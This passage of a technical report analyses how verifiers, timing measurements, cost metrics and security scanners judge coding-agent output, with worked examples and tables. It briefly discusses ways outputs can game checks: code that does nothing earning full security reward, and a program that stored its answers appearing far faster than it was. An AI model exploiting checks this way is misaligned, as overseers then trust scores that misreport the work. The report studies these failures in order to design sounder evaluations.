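The rate f depends on both the verifier and the model, so it can change when the verifier stays the same. In Iyengar's data, HumanEval's tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the rank correlation between a model's accuracy and its f was 0.97. A plausible reason is that strong models make subtler mistakes, while a weak model's programs often fail on any input.

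Iyengar calls this a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, who had reported that *weaker* models produce more false positives. Both results can be true because they use different denominators. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that were wrong, and Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that passed. For example, if every correct program passed, and 10% of the weak model's programs and 85% of the strong model's were correct, then with Iyengar's values of f, about 12% of the weak model's passing programs would be wrong, compared with 5% of the strong model's.

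For verifiers that give a score, Iyengar traces the effect to the threshold. With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 scoring models passed more wrong answers from a larger Llama model than from a smaller one. After Iyengar reset each threshold so that 90% of correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 still did, which is what chance would produce. Pass/fail tests can't be corrected this way because they have no threshold to reset. The models in both studies are old, so the exact rates matter less than measuring again whenever the agent's model changes.

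### When to pay for a stronger check

Requiring two verifiers to pass an answer can lower f, but real verifiers tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the gain. If a second verifier had the same error rates as the one in the example above (t = 0.95, f = 0.1) and made its mistakes independently, accuracy would rise from 80% to 97%. On MATH-500, however, a third of the wrong answers passed at least six of eight language-model judges. Taking the majority of nine judge calls instead of one raised t from 0.93 to 0.96 but also raised f from 0.51 to 0.53, so t/f fell slightly. On GPQA, the extra calls helped because they lowered f.

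The alternative is a check of a different kind, such as an expert's review or a long investigation by an agent, and these are too expensive to use on everything. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, work out when to use one. Suppose a cheap verifier gives each candidate a score w that equals its probability of being correct. A strong check costs $1, accepting a wrong candidate costs $20, and rejecting a correct one costs $5. There are three options:

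- Accepting has an expected cost of 20(1 − w), which is below $1 when w is above 0.95.
- Rejecting has an expected cost of 5w, which is below $1 when w is below 0.2.
- Between 0.2 and 0.95, the strong check is cheapest.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that a two-threshold rule like this one is optimal when the cheap score is calibrated, meaning, for example, that 70% of candidates with a score of 0.7 are correct. In this example, the strong check would never be worth buying if it cost more than $4, because guessing costs the most at a score of 0.8, where it costs $4 on average.

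A verifier's scores have to be decisive as well as calibrated. A verifier that gives every candidate the average success rate is perfectly calibrated but useless. The scoring method that Sun and colleagues tested scored all 180 runs between 0.34 and 0.63, so its scores, taken at face value, would send every run to the strong check.

In practice, developers rarely know whether a score is calibrated. Kiyani and colleagues therefore give an algorithm that learns the thresholds during use. The developer sets a target for each kind of error, and the algorithm moves the thresholds whenever a strong check shows that the score was wrong. It also sends a small random share of the confident cases to the strong check, because it could not otherwise detect mistakes among them.

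They tried it on small Sudoku puzzles, where a model proposes one digit at a time and one wrong digit usually ruins the puzzle.

| Rule | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Strong check on every step | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Two thresholds, 1% error targets | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Two thresholds, 5% error targets | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| Two thresholds, 10% error targets | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Cheap score only | 33.6% | 0 |

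With the 1% targets, the algorithm used 46% fewer strong checks and lost about one point of accuracy. The saving was smaller on the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems, because the weak checker's scores were less decisive there. The algorithm solved 60% of these problems with 2 strong checks per problem, while running the strong check on every answer solved 63.5% with 2.8 per problem.

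These experiments define the strong check's verdict as correct. A real strong check has its own f, and the ceiling formula applies to it too. Agent-as-a-Verifier, for example, would be an expensive second stage and still approved failing runs.

### The selection gap

The selection gap is the score an oracle would get by choosing from a pool of candidates, minus the score the deployable verifier gets by choosing from the same pool. It measures how many problems had a correct candidate in the pool when the verifier chose an incorrect one.

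| Pool | Verifier | Verifier's score | Oracle's score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu's five programs per problem | Public tests | 80.47% | 84.07% | 3.60 |
| Hu's five programs per problem | Model-written tests | 75.03% | 84.07% | 9.04 |
| Five Terminal-Bench runs per task | Agent-as-a-Verifier | 89.9% | 96.6% | 6.7 |
| Five Terminal-Bench runs per task | Model scores the record | 83.1% | 96.6% | 13.5 |
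| Up to 10,000 MATH answers per problem | Majority vote | 43% | 98% | 55 |

The MATH figures, which come from Iyengar's analysis of answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, show how much the gap depends on the size of the pool. In the worked example with p = 0.3, the gap grows from 1.5 points with one candidate to 18 with ten and almost 20 with a hundred, although the verifier's error rates stay the same. Asgari and colleagues' adjusted judges had gaps of only 0.3 to 4.6 points, but their agents made at most two attempts per task. Gaps are therefore comparable only between verifiers that chose from the same pool.

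The pool also has to be fixed before either choice. When Li and colleagues gave the search without an attacker all of the hidden tests, it solved 55.3% of the APPS problems, 5.7 points more than their full system. This difference isn't a selection gap, because the hidden tests affected which programs the solver wrote as well as which one it submitted.

The gap can be small even when the verifier is inaccurate. If the agent produced almost no correct candidates, the oracle's score is low too, and a better verifier would change little. When the gap is large, correct candidates already exist, so money is better spent on lowering f than on generating more candidates.

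## Measuring running time and cost

In the search-endpoint example, patch A ran 20 ms faster than patch D. But the measured time for the same program varies from run to run. If the server had been less busy while the engineer timed D, the reading might have been 150 ms instead of 200 ms. D would then have appeared faster than A and joined the Pareto front.

The time an agent spends writing a patch belongs with the tokens and money used to produce it, not with the endpoint's latency.

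### Making the differences larger than the noise

In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) wanted to train models to write faster programs. When they rewarded short running times on an existing collection of programming-contest problems, the programs barely got faster. One reason was that the tests were designed to catch wrong answers and used tiny inputs, so each took 0.088 seconds on average.

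They describe a time reading as

observed time = true time × (1 + m) + a,

where m is a proportional disturbance, such as a processor running 5% slow, and a is a disturbance of fixed size, such as a wait before the program starts. Larger inputs make a less important. A delay of 50 ms is more than half of an 88 ms test but only 1% of a 5-second one.

Repeating the measurement also helps, but it can take many repeats. Suppose each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 30 ms, and one program is truly 10 ms faster than another. With n runs of each, the difference between their averages has a standard error of 30 · √(2/n) ms, so reducing it to 5 ms, half the true difference, takes 72 runs of each program. If larger inputs increase the true difference to 100 ms and the error stays the same, one run of each program distinguishes them more reliably than 72 runs did on the smaller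 inputs.

Chambon and colleagues had a model write programs that generate large test inputs. The new tests took 0.334 seconds on average, and 6.9% of them took more than a second, compared with 0.4% of the original tests.

They also kept only problems whose tests vary enough in running time. For each test, they averaged the running times of correct human solutions. They divided the interquartile range of these averages (the width of the middle half) by their median and required a result of at least 0.3. With the new tests, 48.2% of problems qualified, compared with at most 3.8% with the original tests. Training on the problems that didn't qualify produced 43.5% fewer programs that were both correct and as fast as the top 30% of human solutions. An engineer without human solutions could compute a similar figure from the current program's running times.

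### Isolating and recalibrating the machines

Even with good tests, running times are unreliable if the machine is doing other work. When Chambon and colleagues timed programs on machines that were also running training, the rank of unchanged code against human solutions shifted by 41.2 percentile points on average. For example, a program could place 30th out of 100 in one measurement and 71st in the next.

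They tried to correct these readings with a formula that converts times measured on a busy machine into times on an isolated one. On 36,660 pairs of readings, the formula's predictions were less accurate than always guessing the average, so they moved all timing to a separate group of machines that isolates each run.

Isolated machines drift too, because operators upgrade the software and the load changes. This matters when a new program's time has to take its place among times stored weeks earlier. Chambon and colleagues corrected the stored times with a straight line,

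current time = α × stored time + β,

and in their fit β was 53 ms. That is more than the 30 ms between patches B and E, so an engineer who timed one before such a shift and the other after it could get their order wrong. The correction raised the rank agreement between stored and fresh measurements from 0.54 to 0.96, where 1 means the same order. (Applying one line to every stored time wouldn't change their order, so the gain presumably comes from rankings that mix times from different periods.)

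For their final comparisons, they shuffled the tests of all the trained models together and ran them in shared sessions, with human solutions included for calibration. The engineer could similarly replay logged requests on one idle machine, alternating between the old endpoint and the five patches so that any slowdown in the machine affects all six.

Drift harms some comparisons more than others. Chambon and colleagues deliberately distorted the calibration and found that the scores changed, but the order of the trained models mostly stayed the same. Those scores are averages over 302 problems. Drift is probably much more likely to change the ranking of two similar patches, or the result for a patch that narrowly meets a fixed limit.

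### Turning many times into one score

A program has a separate running time on every test, and some ways of combining them withstand noise better than others. Chambon and colleagues simulated pairs of programs in which one was 20% slower on average, and compared two rules for finding the faster one:

- **A time limit.** A program wins if it finishes every test within the limit and the other doesn't.
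- **A count of wins.** The program that is faster on more of the tests wins.

On short tests with random delays of around 100 ms, the time limit found the faster program only about 55% of the time, close to chance, even with the best possible limit, chosen after seeing the results. Under this rule, the verdict depends on the slowest test, so one delay there can change it. Counting wins stayed clearly better than chance because delays on different tests tend to cancel out. On longer and more numerous tests, both rules worked over a much wider range of noise.

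A program can also be scored against a group of human solutions. Chambon and colleagues tried 17 formulas and chose one that ranks the program among those solutions on each test, then averages the ranks. Repeating the measurement changed this score by about 3 percentile points, while strong and weak solutions were 47 points apart.

Counting instructions instead of seconds would avoid much of the noise. One objection is that the count does not measure wall-clock time, which is what a user waits for.

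### Three places to apply time pressure

A training system can favor faster programs at three points. Before a run, it can choose which tests to use. During the run, it can stop any test that exceeds a time limit. After the run, it can rank the program's recorded times against those of other programs.

Chambon and colleagues tried all of these on Qwen 2.5 7B, a small language model. Each row below shows the result of one training run or the average of several. In the rows with time pressure, a program earned the full reward only if it met both the correctness and speed requirements. The later section on combining scores compares this rule with others.

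| Time pressure in training | Correct | Correct and in the faster half of human solutions | Uses human times to score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, original tests | 43.5% | 18.0% | No |
| None, improved tests | 46.9% | 20.6% | No |
| Before: only tests that human solutions finish in under 2 s on average | 46.9% | 29.2% | Yes |
| During: 2 s limit | 46.6% | 22.1% | No |
| During: 0.5 s limit | 47.3% | 29.4% | No |
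| During: limits set by the best 20% of human solutions | 39.2% | 26.6% | Yes |
| After: rank in the top 30% of human solutions | 46.2% | 31.3% | Yes |

The row for choosing tests also involves a time limit, because the system matched the limit to the tests it chose. Dropping tests that all programs take a long time to run lets the system use a tighter limit without failing good programs.

The 0.5 s limit and the ranking did about equally well. The ranking leads by 1.9 points in the third column, but Chambon and colleagues estimate that one training run's score there is uncertain by ±1.4 points, so the difference between two runs is uncertain by about ±2.0. That column also favors the ranking, since it measures nearly the same thing that the ranking rewarded. Chambon and colleagues also judged the trained models by 60 criteria, including limits and test filters. The model trained with the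 0.5 s limit was within a point of the best on 54 of them, and the model trained with the ranking on 52.

### Time scores without reference times

A 0.5 s limit is practical in deployment because checking it requires only the candidate's own running times. A company can therefore apply one to a task that nobody has solved before.

Choosing the limit is harder. A limit of 2 s was barely better than no time pressure, and the limits set by the best human solutions lowered correctness by almost 8 points. Chambon and colleagues trained with a limit of 0.5 s and found that it worked by ranking the results against human solutions. A team with a new task can't do that, and there is no particular reason to expect 0.5 s to suit a different program. Chambon and colleagues also used other settings, not this one, for their larger models.

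Human solutions shaped the tests behind every row with improved tests, including the 0.5 s one:

- A model saw a correct human solution when it wrote each input generator.
- The expected outputs came from agreement among human solutions.
- Tests on which more than 90% of the correct human solutions ran out of time were candidates for removal.
- The choice of problems depended on how long human solutions took.

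The experiment therefore shows that a time score can work without human times once human solutions have helped to build the tests, but not that a team could build equally good tests without those solutions.

A team that wants to speed up an existing program can use the program itself in place of an oracle, provided that its output is right. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) use this approach in *Multi-step SWE* for 18 tasks on real software libraries. They removed the fast, hand-tuned code from each library, leaving a version that is correct but slow, and asked agents to speed it up. Their verifier requires the new code to give the same output as the slow version (within a stated tolerance on two tasks). It then measures the speedup of each function on different inputs and takes the geometric mean.

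Their pass mark does need a reference solution, because it is the speedup that solution achieved. Of the steps that failed, 88.2% had correct output but fell short of this mark. The marks range from 1.2× to 37.6×, so no single number could replace them. A company could instead rank candidates by speedup, or set a limit based on what its users need, such as an answer within 100 ms.

This verifier counts a function that became slower as unchanged. If one function becomes four times faster and another four times slower, the score is √(4 × 1) = 2×, although the plain geometric mean is 1×. A team whose users depend on both functions should leave out that rule. Repeated runs reduce noise, but each should use a slightly different input, as this verifier's timed calls do. In an early version that reused the same inputs, a program that stored its answers appeared to be 194 times faster, compared with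 38 times for the reference solution.

### Four measures of cost

Developers measure the cost of an agent's work in four main ways:

- **Tokens** are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a model reads and writes.
- **Money** is what the developer pays for those tokens, plus any charges for tools and machines.
- **Model calls** are the number of times the agent's software asks the model for output.
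- **Wall-clock time** is how long the work takes from start to finish.

Token count alone doesn't determine cost in money, because different tokens have different prices. An agent's software sends the conversation so far with every call, and providers usually charge less for text they have recently processed and cached. *Policy-Guided Stepwise Model Routing for Cost-Effective Reasoning* (2026) lists prices for GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, of $0.40 per million tokens for new input, $0.10 for cached input and $1.60 for output, so an output token costs 16 times as much as a cached input token.

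Huang and colleagues measured both for five agents that ran the same model on the same 18 tasks. MemoHarness is their own.

| Agent | Input tokens (millions) | Cached share of input | Output tokens (millions) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemoHarness | 14.18 | 94% | 0.22 | $6.89 |
| Codex | 8.23 | 53% | 0.19 | $10.28 |
| Claude Code | 7.32 | 42% | 0.11 | $9.51 |
| OpenCode | 5.48 | 93% | 0.05 | $2.34 |
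| Terminus | 3.96 | 24% | 0.09 | $6.68 |

MemoHarness used the most tokens but was only the third most expensive. Terminus used the fewest but cost almost three times as much as OpenCode. Huang and colleagues nevertheless chose tokens as their tiebreaker because token counts were available for every run. That rule would penalize a configuration for reading a lot of cached text, even if it cost almost nothing. Dollar figures are also imperfect because they change with the provider's prices and with how often the cache is available.

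The number of model calls is a poor measure of running time or cost. In *IR2Solve* (2026), two methods for turning a written problem into a formal optimization model each made one call, but one used 16,031 tokens and the other 7,954. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), an agent framework called OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as one called Goose, although its runs had only about 1.2 times as many turns. Part of that gap may exist because the two frameworks count tokens differently, so the provider's bill is a safer source for the count.

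Wall-clock time depends on how the runs are scheduled. Ten 15-minute runs take two and a half hours in sequence and 15 minutes in parallel. Running them in parallel means paying for all ten, even if the first would have been good enough. Latency also varies with the provider's load, and Huang and colleagues left it out of their selection rule because it was less stable than token counts.

The model's settings also have to stay fixed. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), raising one model's thinking effort from low to maximum multiplied the cost of a run by 3.6 to 6.5, depending on the task. A tight turn limit can make an agent look cheaper and worse than it is. The paper's experiments first stopped every run after 60 turns, which cut off runs with brief task descriptions more often because those runs took more turns. With a limit of 120 turns, 108 of the 112 runs that had hit the first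 limit finished successfully.

### Which spending to count

Producing, running and checking an output all cost money, and which of these costs matter depends on the decision. In a choice between finished patches, only the running cost is still to be paid. In the first section's table, patch E cost $0.50 more to produce than A and answers a slow request 60 ms sooner. If those 60 ms are all processor time, at $0.05 an hour, E recovers the extra $0.50 after 600,000 slow requests. A busy website might get that many in a day, but an internal tool might never get that many.

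When the output is itself an agent, running it is the recurring expense. In *Autonomous Agent Learning in Production* (2026), the company LithosAI describes an automatic search for better agents, which produced one that costs $0.24 per bug-fixing task instead of $0.55. Those figures exclude the search itself, which cost a few hundred dollars. If the search cost $300, it would pay for itself after about 970 tasks. *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) also separately reports its preparation cost, the one-time cost of rewriting its agents' instruction files. Reporting preparation and running costs separately lets readers work out whether the preparation would pay for itself over their own number of tasks.

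Evaluations often leave out the cost of checking. *SWE-Clar* (2026), a benchmark in which agents question a client about incomplete requirements and then build the software, reports $5.39 per task for GPT-6 Astra and $11.03 for Claude Fable 5.1. These amounts cover the coding agent's calls but not the models that play the client, supervise the conversation and judge the result. That is reasonable for comparing coding agents, but a company that also pays for a judge on every task needs to add the judge's cost. Measuring running time can also slow training noticeably, and the extra tests made the training runs of Chambon and colleagues about 25% longer.

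### Cost per accepted result

An agent that is cheap to run may need many attempts. Suppose each run costs c, each check costs k, and the checker accepts a share s of the results. If attempts are independent, the first acceptance takes 1/s attempts on average, so the expected cost per accepted result is

(c + k) / s.

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) introduced a similar measure, the cost of one attempt divided by the probability that it is correct. This report uses the probability of acceptance instead, because a deployed system can observe acceptance, and adds the cost of checking.

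Take three fictional agents that fix bugs, with a check that costs $1.00 per patch:

| Agent | Cost per run | Share accepted | Cost per accepted patch, runs only | Cost per accepted patch, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $0.30 | 10% | $3.00 | $13.00 |
| Medium | $0.90 | 45% | $2.00 | $4.22 |
| Large | $2.00 | 80% | $2.50 | $3.75 |

The small agent costs the least per run but the most per accepted patch, whether or not the cost of checks is included. The medium agent costs the least per accepted patch if checks are free, but the large agent costs the least if each check costs a dollar, because it needs fewer checks.

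Capping the number of attempts doesn't change these figures for a single task, because the cap reduces the expected spending and the chance of an accepted patch by the same factor.

Accepted patches can still be wrong. Suppose, as in the previous section's example, that the checker accepts 95% of correct patches and 10% of wrong ones. The small agent's 10% acceptance rate is then what we would see if all its patches were wrong, in which case its cost per *correct* accepted patch would be infinite. The other two acceptance rates imply that 41% of the medium agent's patches and 82% of the large agent's are correct, so a correct accepted patch costs $4.86 with the medium agent and $3.83 with the large one.

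The measure is also imprecise when it is estimated from few runs. If the small agent's 10% came from only 20 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its cost per accepted patch would extend from about $4 to more than $100.

A cheaper agent can cost less per solved task even if it solves fewer tasks. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) compared four agent configurations on 300 tasks. The cheapest cost $0.10 per task and solved 65.67% of them, or $0.16 per solved task. The most accurate cost about five times as much, at $0.52 per task, and solved 76.67%, or $0.68 per solved task.

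The difficulty of the task can change which model costs less per correct answer. Erol and colleagues calculated the expected cost of a correct answer when a team has one model and can fall back on a human expert wherever the expert is cheaper. For adding two-digit numbers, the small model Llama-3.1-8B cost $0.00005 per correct answer and OpenAI's o3-mini cost $0.0011. For problems from a hard mathematics competition, the small model cost $15.33 and o3-mini cost $2.03, because with the small model most of the work went to the expert. The models are from 2024 and early 2025, but the pattern doesn't depend on their age.

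Dividing an average cost by an average success rate hides differences between tasks. Suppose a run costs $1, and an agent succeeds 90% of the time on one task and 10% of the time on another. The average success rate is 50%, so the calculation gives $2 per success. Repeating each task until it succeeds costs an expected $1.11 for the easy one and $10 for the hard one, an average of $5.56 across the two tasks.

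The cost per success should therefore be calculated for each task and then averaged, like the accuracy ceiling in the previous section. Calculating it for each task also helps to decide when to stop. Suppose an engineer would do either of these two tasks for $8, checks are free and perfect, and nobody knows which task is the hard one. After one failure, the task has a 90% chance of being the hard one, and the next attempt has an 18% chance of success. That attempt costs $1 and saves $1.44 on average, so it is still worth making. After two failures, the chance of success falls to 11% and the expected saving to $0.88, which is less than the $1 cost of another attempt, so the task should go to the engineer.

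## Scoring security with scanners

Patch B in the search-endpoint example passes the same 40 tests as patch A and is faster and cheaper. Its only drawback is one serious finding from the scanner. An engineer deciding how much that finding should count against B needs to know how often a scanner's warnings are right and how often a flawed patch produces no warning.

### Patterns and data flow

A static scanner reads code without running it. It looks for known types of weakness and usually labels each finding with a number from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalog. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes how three common scanners work:

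- **Bandit** turns a Python program into a syntax tree, which is an outline of its statements and how they nest, and runs a set of checks on the tree.
- **Semgrep** compares the code with rules that follow the syntax of the programming language.
- **CodeQL** stores the code in a database and traces how data moves between functions.

Suppose patch B saves time by pasting a visitor's search text directly into a database command. This flaw, called SQL injection, lets a visitor type text that the database runs as part of the command. A simple pattern rule might flag every command that the program assembles from pieces of text, even when all the pieces are fixed and harmless. A data-flow check treats the search text as untrusted and follows it through the program. It reports a problem only if the text reaches the database without passing through a step that makes it safe.

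Pattern rules can't detect missing authorization checks, flaws in business logic or weaknesses that depend on runtime behavior. If an endpoint gives private documents to anyone who requests them, every line of its code may look ordinary because the flaw is a missing check.

### Tests that attack the program

A dynamic security test runs the program and attacks it. *BaxBench* (2025) has 392 tasks in which a language model writes the server side of a web application. The benchmark runs functional tests on each application and then tries real exploits against it. A successful exploit is strong evidence of a flaw, but an application that withstands the exploits tried may still be vulnerable to others.

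*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark whose security tests come from the history of open-source projects. In each of its 186 tasks, an agent must build a feature that human developers built with a vulnerability and later repaired. The tests that came with the repair fail on the old version and pass on the repaired one. The agent never sees these tests, and the task description doesn't mention the vulnerability.

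These tests are an oracle because someone had to find the flaw before writing them. A company with a new feature can run a scanner, its own attack tests for risks it already knows about, and exploits that a model writes for that feature.

### How much working code is insecure

On *BaxBench*, exploits succeeded against about half of each model's correct programs. On SusVibes, the agent that completed the most tasks wrote working code for 57.0% of all tasks and code that was both working and secure for 11.8%, so about four in five of its working patches were insecure. *SecureVibeBench* (2025) has 105 tasks in C and C++ and checks security with both scanners and dynamic tests. The best agent wrote correct and secure code for 23.8% of those tasks.

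Newer models do better. Endor Labs, a company that sells security software, runs an extended version of SusVibes. The first two rows below come from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, and the other two from Haynes (2026), *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*. The last column is the third column divided by the second.

| Agent and model | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working patches |
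|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 (February 2026) | 55.3% | 7.8% | 14% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

Even in the last row, most patches that passed the functional tests still had the flaw. In one task, for example, a compiler has to copy an array's data before it records the array's new length. Haynes notes that every functional test still passes after reversing these steps, but programs can then write outside the array.

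Finding the 67 secure patches among Fable 5.1's 156 working ones requires checking them all. Haynes assumes half an hour of review per patch at $100 an hour, so the review would cost $7,800, compared with $672 for the agent's run.

Exploit-based tests are sometimes wrong too. Zhao and colleagues found that some developers' tests would reject a secure solution that differed from the original repair, so people reviewed every security test and rewrote the faulty ones. Compagna (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*, describes excluding tasks whose tests require details that an agent could hardly guess. Endor Labs also corrected an earlier scoring rule that had wrongly passed some patches and failed others. The remaining uncertainty is probably small compared with the gap between working and secure code. Compagna gives Fable 5.1's secure rate as 36.9% instead of 37.4%, a difference of one patch.

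### What an empty report is worth

Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026), in *Beyond Static Guarantees*, tested how often code is exploitable when scanners report no problems. They ran Bandit and Semgrep on 1,355 Python files from three collections of security-sensitive code, and neither scanner reported anything for 654 of them. A small language model then listed 394 suspected weaknesses in 235 of these 654 files. An agent built on the same model wrote exploits and ran them in isolation. A weakness counted as confirmed if at least three of five attempts succeeded. The agent confirmed weaknesses in 83 files, or 12.7% of the 654. Including files with only partial evidence raises the total to 95, or 14.5%.

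The true rate could be higher, because the agent attacked only the weaknesses the first model suspected. But ordinary code would probably have a lower rate than these collections. Of the 120 confirmed weaknesses, 106 came from RedCode, a collection of adversarial scenarios. In SecurityEval, a set of hand-curated programming tasks, the agent confirmed only 2 of 37 suspected weaknesses.

Using the same model for both agents is another problem, since the second may share the first one's mistakes. The second agent confirmed all 29 suspected weaknesses in two categories of poor random numbers, often by showing that the program used an ordinary random number generator. Pourleyli and colleagues point out that such flaws are easy to demonstrate and often less harmful than others.

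Both scanners missed some categories of weakness entirely. Neither reported any cases of missing authorization or weak password hashing in the 1,355 files, yet the agent confirmed 6 cases of missing authorization and 9 of weak password hashing in the clean files. A score of zero findings therefore gave no information about those weaknesses.

The scanners took 77 seconds to check the whole collection. Finding and exploiting the suspected weaknesses took 28.7 hours and 96 million tokens, or about two and a half minutes and 147,000 tokens per clean file. That is practical for a patch that is about to go live, but slow for a search that scores thousands of candidates.

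This study can't show how often scanners raise false alarms, because the agent didn't attack the files they had flagged. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) measured both false alarms and missed vulnerabilities, using human-checked labels instead of exploits. Of 1,080 code samples written by language models, 61% were secure. Semgrep classified nearly the same share, 60%, as secure, but only 65% of its verdicts matched the labels. CodeQL classified 80% as secure, and 61% of its verdicts matched the labels.

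If these percentages cover all the samples, we can calculate the error rates from them. Let *a* be the share of samples that are secure and that Semgrep called secure. The share that are insecure and that Semgrep called insecure is then 1 − 0.61 − 0.60 + *a*. These two shares must add up to 0.65, so *a* = 0.43. The same calculation for CodeQL gives *a* = 0.51.

| | Semgrep | CodeQL |
|---|---|---|
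| Secure samples that pass (t) | 70% | 84% |
| Insecure samples that pass (f) | 44% | 74% |
| Secure share of the samples that pass | 72% | 64% |

Before any scan, a sample had a 61% chance of being secure. A clean CodeQL result raised this only to 64%. Calling every sample secure would have matched the labels as often as CodeQL did. Results will vary with the programming language and the rules in use, so a team should measure t and f on its own code.

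### Adding more checkers

Combining a scanner with other static checks might reduce these errors. *Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory* (Rajan, 2025) describes CodeX-Verify, which combines four checkers, one each for correctness, security, performance and style. None of them runs the code. The security checker looks for dangerous patterns and for passwords or keys left in the code.

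Rajan tested every combination of checkers on 29 handmade samples. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Checkers | Bugs caught (of 24) | Good samples flagged (of 5) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security alone | 1 | 0 | 20.7% |
| Correctness alone | 19 | 2 | 75.9% |
| Correctness and security | 17 | 2 | 69.0% |
| Correctness and performance | 20 | 2 | 79.3% |
| All four | 18 | 2 | 72.4% |

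Used alone, the security checker caught one bug. A checker that never reported anything would have scored 17.2%, as the performance and style checkers did. The test is partly unfair, because many of the bugs had nothing to do with security. But adding the security checker to the correctness checker also lowered accuracy.

The October 2025 version of the paper nevertheless reports a gain of 39.7 points from using several checkers. That figure compares all four checkers together with the average of each checker's result on its own, and three of them caught almost nothing. The correctness checker alone did better than the full system.

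On a larger set of 99 samples, the full system caught 54 of 71 bugs and wrongly flagged 14 of 28 good samples. Its accuracy was 68.7%, lower than the 71.7% it would have reached by flagging every sample. It caught seven of the eight samples listed in the results as security vulnerabilities, but eight samples are too few to establish a detection rate. Rajan also ran it on 300 patches that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote for real bug reports, and it passed six of them without a warning. Those patches had no labels, so the result shows how strict the system is but can't be used to judge its accuracy.

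### Turning findings into a score

A team can turn a scanner's list of findings into a score in several ways. Suppose the code behind the search endpoint starts with two medium and five minor findings. Patch A keeps them all. Patch B removes one medium and three minor findings by deleting some old code, but it adds the SQL injection, which the scanner rates as serious.

| Rule | Patch A | Patch B | Which looks safer |
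|---|---|---|---|
| Number of findings | 7 | 4 | B |
| Weights of 10, 3 and 1 for serious, medium and minor | 11 | 15 | A |
| Weights of 5, 3 and 1 | 11 | 10 | B |
| New findings since the original code | 0 | 1 | A |
| Gate on serious findings | Pass | Fail | A |

**Counting** findings gives a dangerous flaw the same weight as a trivial one, so B gets credit for deleting old code even though it opens the database to attackers. Long programs also tend to have more findings than short ones.

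**Severity weights** can fix this, but somebody has to choose them, because the scanner's severity ratings don't determine the weights. If medium findings have a weight of 3 and minor ones a weight of 1, B looks safer than A whenever a serious finding has a weight below 6.

**Counting new findings** scores the patch by what it changed, and the original code needed for the comparison is always available at deployment. Matching findings in the original code to those in the patched code is difficult. If a patch moves a flawed function to another file, a comparison by file and line number reports an old flaw as new. This rule also gives no credit for removing old flaws, so a team that wants them removed needs to count removals separately.

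**A gate** on serious findings rejects B no matter how fast it is. It relies entirely on the severity ratings and cannot allow for false alarms. Rajan used a gate that fails code for one high-severity security finding or two high-severity correctness findings. At first, the system flagged 80% of good samples. Lowering the severity of style problems cut this to 50%. Allowing more high-severity security findings cut it to 20%, but the share of bugs caught fell from 76% to 42%.

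A team can also investigate a finding before counting it. OpenAI's *Combining security scanners with the Agents SDK* (2026) describes a workflow in which agents examine the code behind each Semgrep or Bandit finding, and only confirmed findings go on to repair. This reduces false alarms but does not catch flaws the scanners missed.

### Code that does nothing

An empty file has no findings under any of these rules, so a search or training run that rewards security alone can succeed by producing code that does nothing. Adding a test score helps only if code that doesn't work gets little credit for security.

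Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, trained a small model on programming problems with the reward

R = 0.6 · R_func + 0.4 · R_sec.

R_sec is based on Bandit's findings and is 1 when there are none. R_func gives partial credit, because a small model rarely passes a test and would otherwise get almost no feedback. A program earns 0.2 if it has valid syntax, 0.4 if it also runs without an error, and 0.6 if it also prints something. The remaining 0.4 depends on the share of tests it passes.

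The formula gives these rewards:

| Program | R_func | R_sec | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has invalid syntax | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Prints a wrong answer | 0.6 | 1 | 0.76 |
| Passes every test, worst security score | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Passes every test, no findings | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

A program that prints a wrong answer scores higher than a correct program that has the worst security score. Neither should be deployed, but the correct program may need only one fix.

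Sijwali and Saha compared four versions of the model on 20 held-out problems. The first was trained only to imitate example solutions, and the other three were also trained on rewards with PPO, a reinforcement learning method.

| Version | Valid syntax | Passed at least one test | No Bandit findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 45% | 0% | 100% |
| PPO-simple | 15% | 0% | 100% |
| PPO-fresh | 25% | 0% | 100% |
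| PPO-continue | 60% | 5% | 100% |

The 5% is one problem out of 20, so it is weak evidence that the training helped. Sijwali and Saha call this a pilot and say it needs a few hundred problems. They also note that the security term couldn't distinguish the models, since every output got the full security score. That score meant very little for many outputs, because Bandit has to build a syntax tree before it can check anything, and 11 of the first version's 20 programs had invalid syntax.

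Their earlier comparison of three larger models shows the same problem more clearly:

| Model | Clean security scan | Passed all tests | Valid syntax |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2-7B | 99.7% | 1.3% | 20.2% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 99.5% | 7.6% | 48.9% |
| DeepSeek-6.7B | 96.3% | 14.3% | 83.4% |

StarCoder2 ranks first for security and last for correctness. Four-fifths of its programs aren't valid Python, so they could hardly contain a working vulnerability.

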